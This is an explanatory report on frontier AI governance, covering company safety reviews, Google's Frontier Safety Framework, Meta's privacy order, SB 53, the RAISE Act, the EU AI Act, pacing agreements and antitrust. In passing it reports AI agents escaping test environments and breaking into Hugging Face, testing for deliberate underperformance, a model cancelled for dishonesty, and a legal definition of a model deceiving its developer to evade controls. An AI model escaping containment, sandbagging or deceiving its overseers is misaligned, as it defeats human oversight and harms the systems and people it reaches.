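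Google had first offered the model as a preview, just as it had called Bard an experiment. These labels can usefully warn people to expect faults and let a company learn from a smaller group of users, but they don't make any harm the model causes less serious. A company that publishes its safety evidence only after the preview can release a powerful model to the public and still say it has not properly launched.

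Without the card, the public also could not tell who had tested the model or when. Google added a mention of outside testers on 28 April but did not name them, according to a timeline in *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful models. After British lawmakers complained that August, Google said that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5, Fortune (2025) reported. But Google told *TIME* that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the March release, so the institute's tests could still find dangers but could no longer inform the decision to launch.

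Google has published its safety reports more promptly since then. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it also published a report on its tests for severe risks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explained the company's approach to Argon on 13 October, the date Google also gives for that model's card. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far more detailed than the six-page document from 2025. It covers independent testing and whether the model noticed it was being tested or deliberately did badly.

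Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it the company's strongest model, with leading cybersecurity skills. Google released it to developers and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). A 13-day gap gives outsiders time to read the safety evidence and object before launch, if the company publishes that evidence with the announcement.

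Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index isn't a reliable way to check whether a card was late, because it gives the date on which each card was published or last updated. It lists Gemini 2.5 Pro under 27 June 2025, so it shows neither the April card nor the three weeks before it when the model had no card.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, contains the company's rules for the most severe dangers. It sets *Critical Capability Levels* in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. A model that reaches one of these levels could cause severe harm without extra protection. Testers also set earlier alert thresholds to give the company time to prepare.

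The February 2025 version made this a condition of release. If a model reached a critical level, staff had to write a safety case, and Google DeepMind (2025) said the model would become generally available only if "the appropriate corporate governance body" approved it. It gave examples of such bodies, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers only to "the appropriate governance function", so outsiders can't tell from it who would have to refuse a launch or whom that person answers to.

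The Launch Review forum may fill this role, since it approves model releases. Google's AGI Futures Council includes board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but it only offers views and recommendations on long-term questions, so it does not give the board a vote on particular launches.

Version 3.1 leaves Google considerable freedom:

| Situation | What Google may do |
|---|---|
| A model sets off an early alert but still seems far from the critical level | Move the alert threshold |
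| A rival's model is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards | Count this as a reason why releasing its own model adds little risk |
| A model reaches a critical level for misuse | Keep developing it and using it internally without the safeguards required for a public release, if its weights are secure enough |
| A model can greatly speed up AI research | Use it internally for high-risk work only after the governance function accepts the remaining risk |

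Moving an alert threshold is sensible if the test was too easy, but staff could also move it to get rid of an inconvenient result. Google's provision on rivals is looser than OpenAI's, which requires a public announcement. Google lists a rival's safeguards as one of several factors in an ordinary assessment, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence a launch without anyone outside Google knowing.

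The fourth rule is stricter than the others because it covers work inside the company. Staff may have to wait before using a new model to build the next one, even if Google has no plans to sell the new model.

### Meta's privacy review

Some Meta employees also wanted to move faster after ChatGPT's release. In January 2023 they circulated memos urging the company to speed up its approval of AI products, one employee told The Philadelphia Inquirer. But Meta could not remove its privacy review the way Google could rewrite its AI process.

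In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking an earlier order by deceiving users about their control over their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order lasting 20 years. The order requires the company to conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and to record its decisions in writing.

Several people outside the product teams check this work. Compliance officers run the privacy programme, and only an independent committee of the board can remove them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify every quarter that the company is complying, and can face penalties for a false statement. An outside assessor examines the programme every two years and must test it independently instead of relying mainly on what managers say. The FTC can have the assessor removed.

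These terms give the review an independent reporting line and make it a duty imposed from outside the company. If Meta dropped the review to meet a launch date, it would risk new penalties as well as bad publicity. The obligation would remain even if the chief executive changed.

The order did not guarantee good reviews. In May 2023 the FTC said that the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme. It proposed barring Meta from launching anything new until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and fought it in court. But the assessor had found the problems and a regulator had learned of them, while nobody outside Google had a comparable right to inspect the review of Bard.

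### Automating the reviewers

In May 2025, NPR, citing internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers generally had to approve an update before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews even in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

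Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, would have people handle new and complicated ones, and was auditing the automated decisions. Current and former employees worried that products would launch faster with less scrutiny. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not judge them mainly on privacy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts problems when a privacy decision depends on answers from a team that is judged mainly on other things.

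Much depends on how well the system sorts the cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that Meta has 1,000 reviews a month and 1,000 hours of expert time, or one hour per case. If a computer handles 900 of the cases, experts can spend ten hours on each of the remaining 100, which could make the review of dangerous products much better. But if the computer wrongly classes 1% of its 900 cases as harmless, nine risky products a month will launch without expert review. The benefit disappears if the company cuts the experts' hours. In October 2025 Meta told staff in its risk organisation that it was cutting jobs there because technology had taken over some of the work.

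### The rules for chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but called such examples mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

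A shortage of reviewers doesn't explain this failure as well, because several departments had reviewed the rules and accepted them. A mandated privacy review might not have prevented it either, since a chatbot can flirt with a child while keeping the child's data secure.

New Mexico, which was suing Meta over child safety, alleged in a January 2026 court filing that Zuckerberg had let minors use companion chatbots despite warnings from safety staff. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively. The company suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters that month while it worked on a version with parental controls, but only after months of pressure from journalists, politicians and courts.

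### A voluntary review and an ordered one

| | Google's AI review, 2022–23 | Meta's privacy review |
|---|---|---|
| Why a product went through it | Usually because its team asked | An FTC order required it |
| What it covered | A wide range of harms from AI | Users' privacy |
| Who checked the reviewers | Google's own executives | A board committee, an outside assessor and the FTC |
| What changed under pressure | Google planned a faster route and considered lower standards | Meta kept the review but planned to automate most of it |

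The order kept Meta's review in place more reliably than Google's principles preserved the reviewers' influence over Bard. It did less to ensure that people reviewed products carefully, which is harder for a regulator to specify. Google's review was easier to weaken but covered more kinds of harm, including the emotional attachment to chatbots that Gennai's team had warned about before Bard's launch. A regulator could combine the strengths of both by ordering a broad review and having an assessor repeat a random sample of the automated decisions by hand. The sample would give an estimate of how many risky products the system had passed, which can't be learned from a count of completed reviews or a signed certificate.

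### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched with much less formal review. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one only the following month. Around the turn of the year, users of Musk's social network, X, got Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, which it posted publicly. X first limited image generation there to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but did not remove the danger. After governments opened investigations and some countries blocked Grok, X said it would stop the chatbot from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. A tester could have found this fault in minutes, without a biology laboratory or a new scientific method. By April xAI was publishing more about its tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, and dangerous abilities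 in weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The card is useful evidence that somebody at xAI ran tests, but not that the testers could stop a launch.

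## Laws and agreements that bind competitors alike

xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card while its rivals were paying for tests and publishing the results. A careful company can lose customers to a careless one. Nothing it does internally can prevent that, but a law or an agreement can if it makes competitors delay their releases too.

### Why a company may lose by waiting alone

Suppose two companies each have a model ready and must choose between launching now and testing for six more weeks. In this example, with invented figures, customers will spend $10 billion on the two models, split evenly if the companies launch at the same time. If only one waits, it gets $2 billion and the other gets $8 billion. Every rushed launch also costs each company $2 billion on average, because a bad accident would bring public anger and restrictions on the whole industry.

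| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A earns $5 billion, B earns $5 billion | A earns $0, B earns $6 billion |
| A rushes | A earns $6 billion, B earns $0 | A earns $1 billion, B earns $1 billion |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to rush or wait. Each earns $1 billion more by rushing, whatever the other does. So both rush and earn $1 billion each, although they would have earned $5 billion each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies.

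Suppose a regulator fines any company that rushes a launch. A fine of more than $1 billion makes waiting the better choice for both companies, so neither has to pay it. If the regulator catches only half of the rushed launches, the fine has to be more than $2 billion.

Companies that compete over many launches can sometimes keep testing for safety without the threat of a fine. If A skips its tests once and B responds by skipping its own from then on, A gains $1 billion now but loses $4 billion at every later launch. This deters A only if B can tell that A skipped its tests, which is hard to see from outside.

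The model is misleading when customers prefer the safer product. If a company that waits alone would get $4 billion of the sales instead of $2 billion, both companies do better by waiting, even without a rule. That may be realistic for faults that customers notice, such as the dishonesty that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but much less so for an AI model's ability to help a few people make weapons.

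A company can also wait six weeks with little harm to itself if its nearest rival is six months behind. And the table leaves out harm to everybody else. Two companies might both be content to rush when the public would want them to wait.

### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that reach into a company's internal safety work.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
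|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety policy and follow it | Much the same | Assess and reduce the most serious risks |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, alongside a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

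SB 53 puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and protects its unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover models that only the company's staff use. The company must report on each new frontier model by the day it launches, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

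The law lets each company set its own thresholds and safeguards rather than limiting how dangerous a model may be. A company breaks the law if it fails to follow them or makes misleading statements about them. This gives a voluntary policy some legal force, but it also gives lawyers a reason to remove any promise the company might find hard to keep. A company can weaken its policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could have made its February 2026 revision this way.

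New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard that companies could not have rewritten for themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing with legislators to drop the ban and replace much of the bill with rules close to California's. New York is still stricter on some points. For example, companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California when nobody is in immediate danger.

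The EU comes closest to setting a standard. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't put numbers on these requirements, so a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

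Under the code, a company must define in advance which risks it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. This can block a release, but the company sets the standard itself. The code also requires several arrangements that companies elsewhere set up voluntarily. A company must make particular people responsible for overseeing and managing the risks, and give them enough staff, money and computing power. It must normally bring in outside evaluators too. What counts as "enough" is open to dispute, but an official can at least ask to see the budget, which nobody could do for the 20% OpenAI promised.

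California's maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The European maximum equals about 11 days of revenue, or roughly $2 billion at that rate. In the hypothetical example, only the European fine would have been large enough to make a company wait.

### Protection for people who speak up

A regulator often learns about a broken safety promise only if someone inside the company reports it. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company if they reasonably believe the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger, or that it has broken the law. The company may not punish them or silence them by contract. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell their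 directors every quarter about the reports it receives.

These protections do not cover an engineer outside the safety staff who sees something alarming, though California's general whistleblower law may help. This omission is significant: at OpenAI, for example, different teams each noticed part of what the agents were doing before the Hugging Face break-in.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, so employees in New York depend on the state's general employment law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as current employees, but most people who build frontier models work in America. Companies that sign the code also promise not to retaliate against workers who raise concerns with the authorities about serious risks.

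### Enforcement so far

SB 53 enforces a company's own safety policy, so vague wording in that policy can be the company's best defence. There seems to be no public case of California fining anyone under the law, but the first well-known complaint shows how one might go. In February 2026, *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model that good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous.

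The Hugging Face break-in exposed another gap. OpenAI published a great deal about it, but Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* pointed out that the company did not have to disclose so much. Of SB 53's four definitions of a critical safety incident, two require death or injury and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue for or against applying the exclusion.

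The European Commission may be the first to bring a serious case. Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. The Commission can demand documents, test the models itself and restrict their sale in Europe.

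But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, the strongest of the three laws does not apply to the most serious failures of 2026.

### Attempts to agree on pace

None of these laws makes companies slow down together, and by summer 2026 many people inside the companies wanted a way to do so. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, The Decoder reported.

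On 28 July, employees of competing companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Platformer later put the number at nearly 1,400. They included Amodei, Pachocki, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Axios reported that the signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

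On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow the improvement of their models now. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a more capable swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage at Hugging Face. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had.

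His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which may be the most useful because evaluators inside every company could tell each one whether its rivals were keeping their word. In the two-company example, that knowledge allows the companies to cooperate without a fine.

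Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing the frontier and that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's objections

An agreement to slow down needs something to measure. In November, Pachocki proposed using *perplexity*, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of four means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called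 the loss.

Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to pass a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although he admitted that this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

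On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman wanted limits even on well-behaved AI because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

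Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't account for what a model learns afterwards, in reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives his figures. The last column is Anthropic's index of general capability.

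| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objected that a company could change its loss by adjusting how it trains or how it formats the test. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers. And a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

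These objections are strong against using loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which already included other measurements. Kaplan wanted to combine several measurements, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's estimates of that speed-up at Anthropic varied widely, so a limit based on it would be hard to enforce. The two companies now agree that they need common measures, but they have not agreed on a number at which either would stop.

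### The competition-law problem

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to improve their products more slowly closely resembles one.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They said the slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They did not object to companies asking the government for regulation, which American law generally lets competitors do together.

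The complaint, which contains no leaked documents, treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the responses to it as acceptance (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and its policy chief confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs use these statements as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

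The case may fail, since discussing safety in public is not the same as agreeing to hold back products. Pachocki's suggestion that each company adopt the limits individually might also help, because companies can lawfully make the same choice independently. But if executives announce one after another that they accept the same limit, a plaintiff could call that an offer and acceptance too.

An agreement between competitors may break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding by its members on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

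AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new rules, though he was giving his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

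Most of the competition-law experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Many wanted official guidance instead. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. Such a letter might be enough for sharing test methods or letting in evaluators. It would be much less reassuring for an agreement to delay products worth billions of dollars, and private plaintiffs could still sue.

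A law would avoid most of this difficulty. If Congress required every company to wait for an outside body to test its model before releasing it, the companies would be obeying an order and would not need an agreement. In September, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a similar national testing law, with the power to block unsafe models.

### The case against common rules

Many critics think the leading companies want rules because rules will keep them in the lead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly complains that a businessman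 with so much at stake is asking for more regulation.

How much a safety rule shields leading companies from competition depends partly on the rule. If testing and paperwork cost every company $50 million a year, that would be a tenth of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but less than a thousandth for Anthropic at its 2026 rate. Revenue thresholds like California's spare start-ups such costs. A limit on capability would stop the most advanced company first and let others catch up. But it could still protect the leaders' sales, because no newcomer could win customers by offering a more capable model.

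A threshold written into law can also become outdated. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations made sense when better models needed much more computing power, but Kaplan wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The law may therefore not require a launch report for some of the most capable models on the market. Legislators could let an agency update the threshold, though companies might then lobby the agency instead.

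Another objection is that companies will treat compliance as paperwork, because the law requires documents. The Federal Trade Commission's privacy order on Meta, for example, did not stop the company from planning to automate most of its reviews. The European code is vulnerable to the same problem, since a company can write a long safety report and still accept whatever risk it finds. The code's effect will depend largely on whether the European Commission ever rejects a report.

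The hardest problem is companies that never join. OpenAI has acknowledged that models developed around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach the current frontier. Suppose the companies in an agreement are six months ahead of everyone else and cut their pace by half, while the outsiders keep going at full speed. The outsiders will catch up in a year. In that year the members will have made six months' progress instead of twelve, which gives them six extra months for safety work. If they slow down less, their lead will last longer, but they will still have gained only six months when it runs out.

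Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. By this rough estimate, the members would need a lead at least that long or a way to slow the outsiders. Outsiders who depend on copying the leaders would slow down anyway. To slow the others, Heck's September proposal also included blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China.
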